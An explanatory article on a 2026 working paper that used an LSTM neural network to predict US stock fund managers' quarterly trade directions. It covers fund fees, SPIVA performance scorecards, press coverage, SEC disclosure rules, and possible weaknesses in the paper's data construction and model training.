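# Predicting fund managers' trades with machine learning: the 2026 Harvard study

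## The study, the news about it and how active funds work

In the working paper *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) found that a neural network can predict, on average, 71% of the decisions that managers of US stock funds make each quarter to buy, sell or hold a stock. They used fund records from 1990 to 2023. The managers whose decisions the network predicted worst later earned higher returns than their peers, and those it predicted best earned lower returns than theirs.

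The result adds to an old argument over whether investors should pay people to pick stocks at all. To understand it, readers need some idea of what those people do and what they charge.

### Active funds, index funds and alpha

A mutual fund pools money from many investors to buy stocks or bonds. In an active fund, managers pick stocks and hope to beat an index, which is a published list of stocks with a rule for how much each one counts. The S&P 500, an American index, covers about 500 large companies and weights each by its market value. An index fund instead holds every stock on the list, or a representative sample, so a company that makes up 6% of the index makes up about 6% of the fund.

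Active funds cost more than index funds. Li (2026), in *Trends in the Expenses and Fees of Funds, 2025*, put the average yearly expenses of stock mutual funds in 2025 at 0.64% of assets for active funds and 0.05% for index funds, or $64 and $5 on $10,000. Funds deduct these expenses from their assets, so investors don't receive a bill, but the difference compounds. If both funds earn 7% a year before expenses, $10,000 grows over 20 years to about $38,300 in the index fund and $34,300 in the active fund. To match the index fund, the active manager has to beat the index by about 0.6 percentage points every year before expenses.

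Part of that extra charge pays for the managers' judgement, which may involve a lot of research on individual companies, industries and regions. Li, an economist at the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association, also gives two other reasons. Active funds put more of their money into small, foreign and specialised companies, which cost more to follow. The average index stock fund is also more than five times as large as the average active one ($15.0 billion against $2.8 billion), so it spreads fixed costs such as audits over more money. Even without stock pickers, an active fund would probably cost more to run than a big index fund.

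Investors pay the fee hoping for alpha, the return left over after subtracting what the fund's exposure to known risks would have earned. Suppose a fund that favours small companies returns 12% in a year when the S&P 500 returns 10%. If a mix of index funds with the same tilt toward small companies would have returned 13%, the fund's alpha is minus 1 point. Journalists often use "alpha" more loosely, for any return above a benchmark such as the S&P 500, and by that definition the fund's alpha is plus 2 points.

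Investors have been moving their money into index funds, including the exchange-traded kind that people buy and sell like shares. By Li's count, index funds' share of the assets in US long-term funds rose from 19% at the end of 2010 to 52% at the end of 2025.

US funds must also publish their holdings, which made the study possible. Comparing a fund's holdings at the end of March with those at the end of June shows which positions grew, shrank or stayed the same. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, holdings had been published quarterly for over two decades. In 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that would have made every month's holdings public. It paused the change in April 2025 and proposed scaling it back on 18 February 2026, as the law firm Sidley explained in *U.S. SEC Proposes to Scale Back 2024 Form N-PORT Amendments* (2026). Under the proposal, holdings would become public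 once a quarter, after a 60-day delay.

### How many active funds beat their index

The usual scorekeeper is S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company behind the S&P 500, which since 2002 has published a scorecard named SPIVA (S&P Indices Versus Active). The latest US edition is from Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026*. They found that 67% of active large-company funds trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026. For all of 2025 the figure was 79%, the fourth-worst in the scorecard's history according to InvestmentNews' *Active managers stumble again in 2025 as large caps dominate* (2026). Funds that specialise in medium-sized and small companies have indices of their own to beat:

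| Share of active US stock funds that trailed their index | Large companies | Medium-sized companies | Small companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 (Ganti and colleagues) | 67% | 74% | 69% |
| Full year 2025 (InvestmentNews) | 79% | 55% | 41% |

The figures in the small-company column vary a lot, and skill may have little to do with it. In 2025 large companies' shares did much better than small ones', which helped small-company managers who also held larger firms. In the first half of 2026 small companies did better, so holding larger firms hurt those managers' results. Ganti and colleagues give this as a possible reason for the 2026 figures. It also illustrates why researchers prefer alpha in the strict sense to a plain comparison with an index.

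Over longer periods the record looks worse. In *Measuring the Managers*, Ganti (2026) reported that there were only three years out of 25 in which a majority of managers investing in large companies beat the S&P 500. Swedroe, who has long argued for index funds, wrote in *Active Management's Persistent Failure* that 95.0% of US domestic stock funds trailed the S&P 1500, a broader index, over the 20 years to 2025.

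That 95% depends partly on how S&P counts funds. It starts with all the funds that existed at the beginning of the period and counts as underperformers all except those that survived and beat the index. Only 47.3% of the funds lasted the full 20 years, so more than half counted as underperformers because they had closed or merged. Even among the surviving funds, only about one in nine or ten beat the index.

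S&P also counts every fund equally, regardless of size. Among funds that hold a broad mix of large companies, 82.5% trailed the S&P 500 in 2025. The index gained 18% that year, while the funds' average return was 14.3%. Ganti also reports that their average return weighted by assets was 19.7%, so the average dollar invested in these funds beat the index.

Three finance professors, Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley, dispute the results of S&P's SPIVA scorecard. They judge closed funds on their performance before closing, weight funds by assets, and compare them with real index funds, which charge fees. By their method, 43% of the money in domestic stock funds outperformed over the five years to 2024, which is still less than half but well above S&P's figure of 15%. The Investment Adviser Association published the numbers in *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA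 U.S. Scorecard States* (2026), and its council of active managers supported the research. S&P licenses its indices to index funds, so both sides have an interest in the result.

Cohen and colleagues' main test compares a fund with others in the same category, as defined by the data firm Morningstar, whereas S&P compares funds with an index. A fund can beat most of its rivals and still lose to the index, because most of those rivals also lose to it.

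### The authors, and how the paper reached the press

Only one of the study's three authors works at Harvard, though news stories tend to call it a Harvard study. Lauren Cohen is the L.E. Simmons Professor of Business Administration at Harvard Business School. He studies the relationships and incentives behind financial decisions, and calls himself "a detective of human behavior" in *Business professor?*, a Harvard Gazette profile by Pazzanese (2026). Yiwen Lu is at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, and Quoc Nguyen is at DePaul University in Chicago.

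Finance researchers knew of the work before the public did. It was on the programme of a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference, *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and Financial Economics* (2025), on 5 December 2025. The NBER is a private American organisation that circulates economists' drafts before journals have refereed them. Jonathan Reuter of Boston College was the paper's discussant, and his slides, *Discussion of Mimicking Finance* (Reuter, 2025), are the most useful criticism of it so far. He called the paper "provocative" and "early-stage". He also paid $49.99 to run it through an AI reviewing service, and asked ChatGPT to critique it and rank it among Cohen's papers, where it came ninth.

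Cohen gave a public lecture on the work in Singapore on 15 January 2026, and Nanyang Business School published the edited questions and answers as *Mimicking Finance* (2026). The moderator, Timothy Tay of UBS Global Wealth Management, asked whether investors should penalise managers for being predictable, but Cohen preferred to talk about pricing. Tay also asked whether "unpredictable" might just mean random, an objection others have raised since.

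The NBER issued the paper in February as Working Paper 34849, with its standard notice that such papers have not been peer reviewed. Justina Lee and Henry Ren reported on it for Bloomberg News on 24 February, in a story that Advisor Perspectives republished. Matt Levine wrote about it the same day in Money Stuff, his Bloomberg column. Levine (2026), in *AI Can Manage Your Mutual Fund*, began by explaining that people used to pay skilled professionals a nice fee to manage their savings, until some finance academics pointed out that they could just buy the whole market. The magazine Entrepreneur had published an article on the study by 26 February. Joachim Klement, a strategist at the investment bank Panmure Liberum, discussed it in a Reuters column on 4 March, which the Jakarta Post reprinted on 9 March.

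In May 2026 IDEAS, an online index of economics research, still listed Cohen and colleagues' paper as an NBER working paper. No revised or journal version has turned up, so the February text is the version to check quoted figures against.

### Three headlines and the paper's wording

Cohen and colleagues write in their abstract that their model can predict 71% of managers' "trade directions", meaning whether a fund increased, reduced or didn't change the number of shares it held in a stock over a quarter. This measure ignores the size of the trade. They add that the prediction works without the manager "making a single trade". This refers only to trades in the quarter being predicted, since the model first trains on five years of the same fund's history.

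The least accurate headline is Entrepreneur's *New Harvard Study Shows AI Could Replace Most Mutual Fund Managers*. The magazine turned the paper's finding, that a model could predict 71% of trade directions, into a claim about most managers. Cohen and colleagues don't estimate how many managers a model could replace or how many jobs would be lost. Entrepreneur wrote that the research suggests "thousands of high-paying finance jobs could become automated", but the researchers say only that technology may affect wages, hiring and job tenure. The article also describes the study as a look at the $54 trillion asset management industry. That is the researchers' figure for all US asset management, and their sample is 1,706 active US stock funds. Cohen had already told Bloomberg, in the story that Advisor Perspectives carried, that the implication was "less about replacing managers wholesale" than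 about repricing what they do.

Read literally, Levine's headline, "AI Can Manage Your Mutual Fund", claims much more than the study found. He is a columnist who likes to joke, though, so perhaps it shouldn't be taken too seriously. The model learns a fund's habits from that fund's own past trades and forecasts the direction of future ones. Somebody running the fund would still have to decide how many shares to trade and on which day. Reuter had drawn this distinction between prediction and replication in December, using Cohen himself as the example. He could predict Cohen's presentation style and ability to publish well, but could replicate neither. The same confusion appears in the paper, where the abstract moves from actions a model can predict to actions it can "thus" mimic, as if the second followed from the first, and the title also refers to mimicry.

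The third headline is closer to the findings. Klement (2026), in *Investors can still outwit AI, but only if they’re unpredictable*, reported both the 71% figure and the better returns of managers whom the model predicted badly. But "only if they're unpredictable" sounds like advice. The paper shows that hard-to-predict managers did better, not that a manager would do better by becoming harder to predict, and Lee and Ren warned in Advisor Perspectives that simply being random was unlikely to work. Klement also wrote that hard-to-predict managers tend to beat "the broader market", whereas the paper compares them with similar funds and with what their known risks would have earned. He attributed their better results to judgement calls that the data can't capture, an interpretation the paper did not test directly.

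His column could also mislead newcomers about which kind of AI predicted the trades, because it discusses the study alongside another in which researchers tested GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama for human biases. Those are generative AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Cohen and colleagues used a different kind of model, a small neural network of a type that dates from 1997, which they call simple. They trained it on data about funds, companies and the economy.

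### Questions for a careful reader

Several of these come from Reuter's slides, including one that ChatGPT raised when he asked it for a critique (the third).

- How faithfully can lists of holdings, published a few times a year, record what managers actually traded?
- Did the model learn from anything that an outsider could not have known at the time?
- How much of the 71% comes from stocks that managers simply left alone?
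- Do the traits that go with predictability, such as a manager's long tenure, make a large difference or only a detectable one?
- Would the gap in returns survive trading costs and other ways of adjusting for risk?
- Does being hard to predict reflect skill, or something else that happens to accompany good returns, such as an unusual portfolio?
- Could someone who knew the direction of a fund's trades, but not their size or timing, reproduce its returns?
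- Do fund companies already pay their hard-to-predict managers more?

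## Building a record of trades from fund filings

Mutual funds don't publish their trades, so Cohen and colleagues had to infer them by comparing each list of holdings with the next. If a fund reported 10,000 shares of a company at the end of March and 12,000 at the end of June, it bought 2,000 more shares than it sold between those dates. Mistakes in the lists or their dates therefore affect the study's 71% figure.

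### Where the data come from

The lists of fund holdings come from Morningstar Direct, a database that collects them from funds' SEC filings and prospectuses. It gives the number of shares and the market value of each stock in a fund. Cohen and colleagues added monthly figures on each fund's assets, returns, expenses and turnover from the CRSP Mutual Fund Database, a standard academic source. They took data on the stocks from a database of company characteristics built by the finance researchers Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen. Interest rates and other economic figures came from FRED, the Federal Reserve's public data service.

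To join the two fund databases, the researchers matched funds by ticker symbol, then matched the rest by CUSIP number, a code that identifies American securities. Many funds sell several classes of shares with different fees, so they took each fund's characteristics from its oldest class.

The finished dataset has 5,434,702 rows for the study's 1,706 funds. Each row is one fund's position in one stock in one quarter, so a fund that holds 80 stocks for ten years contributes 3,200 rows. The dataset includes only a fund's 100 largest positions, so a fund with 300 stocks has its 200 smallest left out. It isn't clear what happens to a stock that slips from 98th place to 103rd without the manager selling any of it.

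The paper's description of its data is inconsistent in two places. Cohen and colleagues write that they excluded sector and international funds, but one of their charts has an "other" group that includes funds with a sector or geographic focus. One of their regressions also has 5,958,755 rows, about half a million more than the whole dataset. Both may have simple explanations, but anyone trying to rebuild the sample would have to ask Cohen and colleagues for them.

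### Which funds are missing

To enter the sample, a fund had to span at least seven calendar years and hold at least ten stocks each quarter. The seven-year minimum allows the model to be trained on five years of a fund's history and tested on the next two.

Cohen and colleagues kept funds that later closed, which avoids the common mistake of studying only survivors. But they left out funds that didn't reach seven years by the end of the data in 2023, such as one that closed in its fifth year or one that opened in 2018. The study also excludes highly concentrated funds, such as those with eight stocks. Cohen and colleagues find that a fund's trades become easier to predict as it ages. If that also holds for funds under seven years old, leaving them out raises the average accuracy.

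The condition seems to apply to managers as well. In the summary statistics, no fund's managers have an average tenure below 28 quarters (seven years), and the authors attribute the long tenures to their seven-year minimum. If so, the sample would exclude a 20-year-old fund that replaced its whole team three years ago, although investors might particularly want to know about such a fund.

The tenure figures have another oddity. The longest-serving manager of each fund has an average tenure of 61 quarters, while the funds themselves are on average only 57 quarters old. Nobody can have run a fund for longer than it has existed. Perhaps the figure includes years at other funds, or perhaps it comes from a later date than the fund's age does. (Cohen and colleagues mention that Morningstar gives some fund characteristics only for the most recent date.)

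### From share counts to buy, hold or sell

For each position, Cohen and colleagues calculate the change in shares over the coming quarter:

$$\text{change} = \frac{\text{next shares} - \text{current shares}}{\text{current shares} + 1}$$

A change of 1% or more is a buy, a change of −1% or less is a sell, and anything in between is a hold. For a fund that starts the quarter with 10,000 shares:

| Shares at the end of the next quarter | Change | Label |
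|---|---|---|
| 10,050 | +0.5% | Hold |
| 10,200 | +2.0% | Buy |
| 9,800 | −2.0% | Sell |

The extra 1 in the denominator hardly affects these numbers. It prevents division by zero when a fund opens a new position. A fund that goes from no shares to 5,000 has a change of 5,000 divided by 1, which counts as a buy.

The 1% band keeps trivial changes from counting as decisions, but the cutoff is arbitrary, and the paper doesn't report results for a wider or narrower one. At 10,100 shares, the position in the table would still be a hold because the change is 0.9999%, but one more share would make it a buy.

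The band is also relative to the size of the position, so the label is a poor guide to the amount of money involved. Adding $3.6 million to a $400 million position is a 0.9% change and counts as a hold, while adding $4,000 to a $200,000 position is a 2% change and counts as a buy. The size of a change no longer matters once it passes 1%, so adding 2% to a holding and tripling it both count as buys.

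The filings also don't show when in the quarter a manager traded. A manager who bought on 2 April and one who bought on 28 June look identical, even if the price rose 30% in between. If a manager buys a stock in April and sells it in June, no trade shows up. Kacperczyk, Sialm and Zheng studied this hidden activity in 2008 using the "return gap", the difference between what a fund earned and what it would have earned without trading. Reuter suggested that Cohen and colleagues sort funds by return gap as well as by predictability.

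Share counts can also change when the manager has no new view about any stock. Suppose investors add money worth 3% of a fund's assets, and the manager invests it in proportion to the existing holdings. Every share count rises by about 3%, so every position counts as a buy, although each stock's weight in the portfolio is unchanged.

### What a stock split would do

When a company splits its shares two for one, each shareholder ends up with twice as many shares at half the price. A fund with 10,000 shares then has 20,000, and the formula gives (20,000 − 10,000) / 10,001, or almost 100%. Without a correction, every fund that held the stock and did nothing counts as a buyer. A reverse split that replaces every ten old shares with one new share turns 10,000 shares into 1,000, which looks like a 90% sale.

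Cohen and colleagues don't describe any adjustment for splits. They may have made one without mentioning it, since correcting share counts is routine in this kind of research, or Morningstar's figures may already include it. Anyone with the data could easily check by seeing whether nearly all the funds holding a stock appear as buyers in the quarter it split.

Without the correction for stock splits, few labels would probably be wrong, because most stocks don't split in most quarters. But the errors wouldn't be random, because companies tend to split their shares after the price has risen a lot. Each split would be recorded as a purchase, which the model would usually fail to predict unless it happened to be predicting a real one. Some stocks that had recently risen could therefore end up among the hard-to-predict positions for reasons unrelated to the fund managers.

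### What US funds have to disclose

The sample covers periods with different disclosure rules. In the 1990s, funds published their holdings in annual and half-yearly shareholder reports, which they filed with the SEC on Form N-30D. Funds later filed these reports on Form N-CSR instead. The SEC's *Form N-CSR* (2017) requires a fund to file within ten days of sending such a report to its shareholders.

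Quarterly disclosure became compulsory in 2004. The law firm Seward & Kissel (2004) told clients that funds would keep using Form N-CSR for the second and fourth quarters of their fiscal year, and would list their holdings for the first and third on a new form, N-Q. The instructions to *Form N-Q* required funds to file it within 60 days of the end of the quarter.

In 2016 the SEC adopted Form N-PORT, which replaced N-Q. Funds now report their holdings for every month, but the public sees only the third month of each fiscal quarter. The SEC's *Form N-PORT Reporting* (2026), its proposal to change the rules again, sets out three versions of this form:

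| Version of N-PORT | Which lists become public | When |
|---|---|---|
| Now in force | Third month of each fiscal quarter | On filing, at most 60 days after the quarter ends |
| 2024 amendments, not in force | Every month | 60 days after the month ends |
| 2026 proposal | Third month of each fiscal quarter | 60 days after the quarter ends |

The 2024 amendments have not taken effect. The Registered Funds Association, an industry group, challenged them in a federal appeals court in October 2024, and the case was on hold in February 2026 while the SEC reconsidered them. By then, the SEC had moved the effective date to 17 November 2027 and given smaller firms until 18 May 2028 to comply.

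The public could comment on the proposal until 24 April 2026. In July the SEC's regulatory agenda still included amendments to N-PORT, according to Business Law Today's *Current Month (July 2026)* (2026), and in September the SEC's *Rulemaking Activity* index still listed them as a proposed rule. No final rule had appeared by early December, so outsiders still get four lists of holdings a year.

One reason the SEC gives for going back to quarterly publication is that outsiders could use more frequent lists of a fund's holdings to work out its strategy or trading intentions, and then trade in ways that raise its costs. Cohen and colleagues used a fund's past lists to predict its next trades.

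Because of the delay, published lists are always somewhat old. The list for the end of March may not appear until the end of May, and the next one may not appear until the end of August, by which time the March list is five months old. Cohen and colleagues' model uses the March list to predict trades from April to June, although an outsider might not see that list until two-thirds of the quarter had passed.

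### Filling in the missing quarters

The model requires a share count for every quarter, but Cohen and colleagues' holdings data are quarterly or half-yearly, depending on the fund's filings. To fill the gaps, they put every position on a monthly calendar, filled each missing month with the last known values, and then kept only March, June, September and December.

Now consider a fund that reports only in June and December, and that buys a few more shares of a company every quarter:

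| | December | March | June | September | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the fund held | 10,000 | 10,300 | 10,600 | 10,900 | 11,200 |
| Shares in the data | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,600 | 10,600 | 11,200 |
| True label for the next quarter | Buy | Buy | Buy | Buy | |
| Label in the data | Hold | Buy | Hold | Buy | |

The manager bought in all four quarters, but the data show a hold, a buy, a hold and a buy. This affects every stock in the fund at once, because the whole March list is a copy of the December list.

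A neural network given five years of this pattern could learn to predict a hold every other quarter, and those predictions would be right each time even if it had learned nothing about the manager. In the extreme case, a model that got all the artificial holds right would need only 42% accuracy on the real quarters to average 71%.

This problem is an inference from the paper's description of its method. The paper doesn't report how many funds or quarters the problem affects, and some funds may have reported quarterly before they had to. When Reuter asked ChatGPT to critique the paper, it raised the related point that an LSTM is meant for long sequences, while these data are sparse quarter-end reports padded with synthetic entries. Reuter thought the criticism "seems legit".

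Artificial holds probably don't account for much of the 71% accuracy, though this is also an inference. Cohen and colleagues found that accuracy was roughly stable from 1995 to early 2023, with a slight rise toward the end. If artificial holds had made up much of it, accuracy should have fallen after quarterly reporting became compulsory in 2004. The first couple of years should have seen the sharpest fall, because a model trained on earlier filings would have kept predicting holds that no longer appeared. The naive rule, which would also have benefited from extra holds, stayed around 52%.

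So carry-forward probably doesn't explain most of the result, though it could explain some of it if funds became more predictable for other reasons at about the same time. The authors mention the spread of quantitative tools and factor investing (choosing stocks by common traits such as size or value). A cleaner test would be to rerun the model only on funds and years with a real report every quarter, but they don't report doing so.

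Quarterly reporting can also lead to trades being misdated, because the rules refer to fiscal quarters and a fund's fiscal year can end in any month. If it ends in October, the fund's lists are for the end of January, April, July and October. Once the gaps are filled in, the January list is used for March and the April list for June. Trades dated April to June in the data would then have taken place from February to April.

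This could give the model an unfair advantage. Suppose it uses information up to the end of March, such as how much money investors put into the fund that quarter. Two of the three months in which the trades it has to predict took place are already over by then, so the model would partly be predicting trades that had already happened. Lagging the inputs by one more quarter would prevent this. According to the paper, all the inputs were lagged, but it doesn't give the lag for each one.

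Cohen and colleagues say they filled gaps in the record for each pair of fund and stock. A stock can be missing because the fund didn't report that month or because the manager sold it, and they don't explain how they told these apart. If a stock briefly goes missing and then reappears, they say they allow the gap to be filled for up to six months. So if a manager sells all of a stock and buys it back four months later, the record may show neither trade.

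The median position in the summary statistics is worth $0, so at least half the rows record a holding of no value. Some of these may be stocks that the manager had already sold, and others may be missing values or empty placeholder rows. A position that stays at zero shares gets the label "hold", which would be very easy to predict. But the 71% figure covers only stocks that the fund held continuously over the preceding quarters, which should exclude most of these rows.

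### What the model gets to see

Cohen and colleagues give the model five groups of inputs:

- The fund: its past returns, the money that investors put in or took out, its size, and how far it leans toward cheap stocks (value) or recent winners (momentum).
- The stock: the company's market value, its book value relative to its market value, its past returns, and its exposure to common risk factors such as size, profitability and investment.
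- Peer behaviour: how often funds in the same Morningstar category increased, reduced or left unchanged their positions.
- The economy: short-term and long-term interest rates, the differences between them, and the extra yield on riskier corporate bonds compared with Treasury bonds.
- The position's own history: its current market value, share counts for up to six past quarters, changes in its weight, and its rank within the fund. A marker also identifies placeholder rows, which exist only to give every fund the same number of slots.

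The list has no news, analysts' reports or company announcements. It also has nothing about the managers, such as their tenure or how much of their own money is in the fund. The authors use those details later to explain why the model predicts some funds better than others.

Cohen and colleagues give conflicting descriptions of the timing of the peer-group rates. They write that the rates, "along with their lags", summarise the "contemporaneous behavior" of similar managers, but at the end of the same section they write that "all features are lagged". Their appendix again lists the rates "plus their lags", which suggests that the model also gets an unlagged version.

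Whether the model can legitimately use a "contemporaneous" peer rate depends on which quarter the rate describes. When the model predicts trades from April to June, the latest peer rate might describe January to March, the last quarter the model has data for. Using that rate would be legitimate, at least for someone who could see every fund's holdings on 31 March, but an outsider would have to wait up to 60 days for many of them.

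If the rate describes April to June, however, the model's inputs include what similar managers did in the same quarter it predicts. Managers in a category often react to the same events, so this could help the model considerably. In the smallest categories, which have only two funds, the rate might even include the fund's own trades and so reveal much of what the model is meant to predict.

In the study's notation, the label dated March describes the change in shares from March to June. Someone could easily make the mistake of averaging these labels across a category and matching them to the other inputs by date, which would give the model information about future trades.

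The paper states that all inputs are lagged, which counts in its favour and is probably what the researchers intended. The text alone can't show whether the data match that statement, but the code would. If the model were run without the peer rates and its accuracy hardly changed, the question would no longer matter for the 71% result.

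## Training a model to predict buy, hold or sell

Cohen and colleagues used a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, to turn five years of inputs and labels into forecasts. An LSTM is a neural network that takes in data in order and keeps a running memory of what came before. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Training runs past examples through the formula and adjusts the parameters until the outputs come closer to the right answers.

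Cohen and colleagues use an LSTM, a design that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, though the study's abstract mentions "frontier advancements" in AI. The large language models behind chatbots use a later design, the transformer, from 2017. A transformer processes a whole sentence at once, while earlier models generally went word by word, as Chicago Booth Review explained in *Can AI Map Wall Street's Genome?* (2026). An LSTM goes step by step, and in this study each step is a quarter.

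### How a memory cell works

An LSTM's memory is made up of cells, each of which stores one number and updates it at every step. Older networks of this family tended to lose information from early steps because the training signal shrank or exploded as it passed back through many steps. The LSTM reduces this problem with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much information passes through.

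Let $x_t$ be the inputs for quarter $t$, $h_{t-1}$ the cells' outputs from the previous quarter, and $c_{t-1}$ the memory from that quarter. The network then calculates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{forget gate:}\quad & f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
\text{input gate:}\quad & i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
\text{candidate:}\quad & \tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)\\
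\text{new memory:}\quad & c_t = f_t \times c_{t-1} + i_t \times \tilde{c}_t\\
\text{output gate:}\quad & o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
\text{output:}\quad & h_t = o_t \times \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

$W$, $U$ and $b$ are the parameters. $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. So each gate is a weighted sum of the new inputs and the previous outputs, which $\sigma$ converts to a fraction.

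Here is one step for a single cell whose memory starts at 0.8, with made-up weighted sums:

| | Weighted sum | After squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Input gate | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| Candidate | −0.55 | −0.50 |
| Output gate | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The cell keeps 90% of its old memory and adds 30% of the candidate, so the new memory is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.57. Its output is 0.6 × tanh(0.57), or about 0.31, which feeds into all the gates in the next quarter.

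The forget gate determines how long information lasts. If it stays at 0.9, 48% of what a cell stored in the first quarter is left seven quarters later, compared with less than 1% if it stays at 0.5. The model learns what to store in each cell during training. One cell might end up tracking something like how steadily a fund has been adding to its biggest positions, but it's usually hard to say what a cell's number means.

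### From a list of stocks to three probabilities

For each quarter, Cohen and colleagues rank a fund's stocks by market value and give each rank a slot. If there are more slots than stocks, placeholder rows fill the empty slots. They then join all the rows into one list of numbers, called a vector. They don't give the number of inputs per stock, but 75 stocks with 30 inputs each would produce a vector of 2,250 numbers.

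The LSTM takes in eight of these vectors in sequence, one per quarter. After the eighth, a final layer converts the cells' outputs into the probabilities of sell, hold and buy for each stock. The model predicts the label with the highest probability.

The model receives the whole portfolio at once, so its forecast for one stock can depend on the others. This is useful because a manager who wants to buy more of one company may have to sell another to pay for it.

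The slots are a problem when holdings change rank. Suppose Apple is a fund's third-largest holding in March and Microsoft its fourth, and they swap places in June. The parameters attached to the third slot then receive Apple's numbers for one quarter and Microsoft's for the next. Each stock's row includes its past share counts, so its history moves with it, which should help. But it isn't clear whether the network's third set of probabilities belongs to a particular stock or to whichever one is in third place. The AI reviewing service that Reuter paid for flagged the description of how the LSTM processes its inputs as ambiguous, and said it "should be clarified for reproducibility".

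The scale of the inputs is also puzzling. Cohen and colleagues write that they didn't need to rescale the inputs because these rely on rankings within the fund. But the inputs include market values and share counts, which can run into the millions, alongside interest rates of a few percent. A share count of 250,000 multiplied by a small weight of 0.02 is 5,000, which would push a gate to 1 and make it very hard to train. If the raw numbers did go in, they probably made the model worse, so they wouldn't explain its high accuracy.

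### Training on five years and testing on the next two

Cohen and colleagues divide each fund's history into overlapping windows of 28 quarters. The first 20 quarters of a window are for training and the last eight are for testing. The window then moves forward by one quarter and the procedure starts again:

| Window | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000 Q1 to 2004 Q4 | 2005 Q1 to 2006 Q4 |
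| 2 | 2000 Q2 to 2005 Q1 | 2005 Q2 to 2007 Q1 |
| 3 | 2000 Q3 to 2005 Q2 | 2005 Q3 to 2007 Q2 |

A fund with 15 years of data has 33 windows, each 28 quarters long. Neighbouring windows share 27 quarters, so together they provide much less evidence than 33 separate tests would.

Cohen and colleagues kept all their data in time order. Many machine-learning projects shuffle their data before splitting it, but that would be a serious mistake here. A model trained on 2006 and tested on 2005 would have learned from later events. Its training data would even contain the fund's share counts for 2005, since every row includes past counts.

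A test in early 2005 needs eight quarters of inputs, and most of these must come from the training period. The published accuracy figures begin in the first quarter of 1995, exactly five years after the data start, which suggests that Cohen and colleagues used inputs from the training period in this way. This is legitimate because someone making a forecast in 1995 could have known what the fund held in 1993. The model must not be given the answer for the quarter it is predicting.

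The five-year training period is a compromise. A longer period would give the model more examples, but some would come from before a change of manager or strategy. By the end of a two-year test period, the model's parameters reflect trading habits that are at least two years old, even though its inputs are recent.

### How the model learns from its mistakes

During training, a loss function measures how wrong the model is. Cohen and colleagues use cross-entropy:

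$$L = -\sum_{c} w_c \, y_c \log p_c$$

Here $c$ runs over sell, hold and buy, $p_c$ is the probability the model gave to each, and $y_c$ is 1 for what the fund did and 0 for the others. The weights $w_c$ could make some mistakes count more, but by default they are all 1. The loss is then minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the fund's action. If the fund bought and the model gave buying a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it gave 0.2, the loss is 1.61.

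The researchers also built an optional version, focal loss, which multiplies each loss by one minus the probability the model gave the correct action. The two losses become 0.01 and 1.29, so training concentrates on cases where that probability is low. The researchers don't say which version produced the 71% figure.

With so many parameters, a network can overfit, which means it memorises its training examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. Cohen and colleagues use two standard methods to limit this. The first, dropout, sets a random 25% of the input values to zero at each training step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. They do the same to the outputs that pass from one quarter to the next. The second, early stopping, ends training when the loss on a separate set of validation data stops improving, or after 50 passes through the training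 data if that comes first.

Early stopping requires validation data, but Cohen and colleagues describe splitting each window only into training and test quarters and don't say where the validation data come from. If they set aside some of the 20 training quarters, the test is still fair, though even fewer examples remain for training. If they used the eight test quarters, which is a common shortcut, training would have stopped when the model did best on the test. That would make its accuracy look better than it is, though probably not by much. The code would show which quarters they used.

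### Ruling out impossible sales

A fund can't sell a stock it doesn't own, so Cohen and colleagues correct the model's output with a mask. If the fund's share count was zero in any of the eight input quarters, they set the probability of a sale to zero and scale up the other two so that they add up to 1 again. For example:

| | Sell | Hold | Buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mask | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
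| After the mask | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The prediction changes from sell to hold.

This rule is stricter than it needs to be. A fund that bought a stock a year ago can sell it today, but the mask prevents the model from predicting that sale. Cohen and colleagues also describe a looser version, which only requires the fund to have held the stock in the last of the eight quarters.

The researchers calculate accuracy using only the stocks for which the mask allows a sale, so the mask never changes a prediction that counts toward the 71%. The strict version of the mask leaves out any stock the fund first bought within the past two years.

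Another mask tells the network to skip any quarter in which every slot is a placeholder, so that it doesn't learn from empty data.

### How little data one fund supplies

Suppose again that a fund has 75 stocks with 30 inputs each, and that the LSTM has 75 cells. (Cohen and colleagues write that the number of cells grows with the number of stocks, but don't give a figure.) Each cell needs four sets of weights, for the three gates and the candidate. Each set has 2,250 weights for the inputs, 75 for the previous outputs and one constant. The total is:

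$$4 \times 75 \times (2{,}250 + 75 + 1) = 697{,}800 \text{ parameters}$$

The final layer adds about 17,000 more.

Twenty training quarters contain 12 or 13 sequences of eight quarters, depending on how one treats the last label. Twelve sequences for each of 75 stocks give 900 labels, so the model would have more than 700 parameters per label. The sequences also overlap heavily, so the labels provide less information than 900 independent labels would.

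This assumes that each fund has its own model, which Cohen and colleagues' wording suggests but doesn't settle. They form windows "for each eligible fund" and describe training models to mimic managers "at the fund level". The network's width also depends on how many stocks the fund holds, and a single network can't accept inputs of different widths. But they also mention a template of 100 slots and an input size that is "fixed and comparable across samples", which would suit one model for all funds. Their results cover about 480 funds in an average quarter. Pooling that many would provide nearly 6,000 sequences and more than 400,000 labels, so overfitting would be much less of a worry.

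Even if each fund has its own model, overfitting can't easily explain the 71%, which was measured on quarters later than those used for training. A model that had only memorised 900 old labels would do very well on the training quarters and badly on later ones. Neural networks with far more parameters than examples also often predict well, for reasons researchers still debate.

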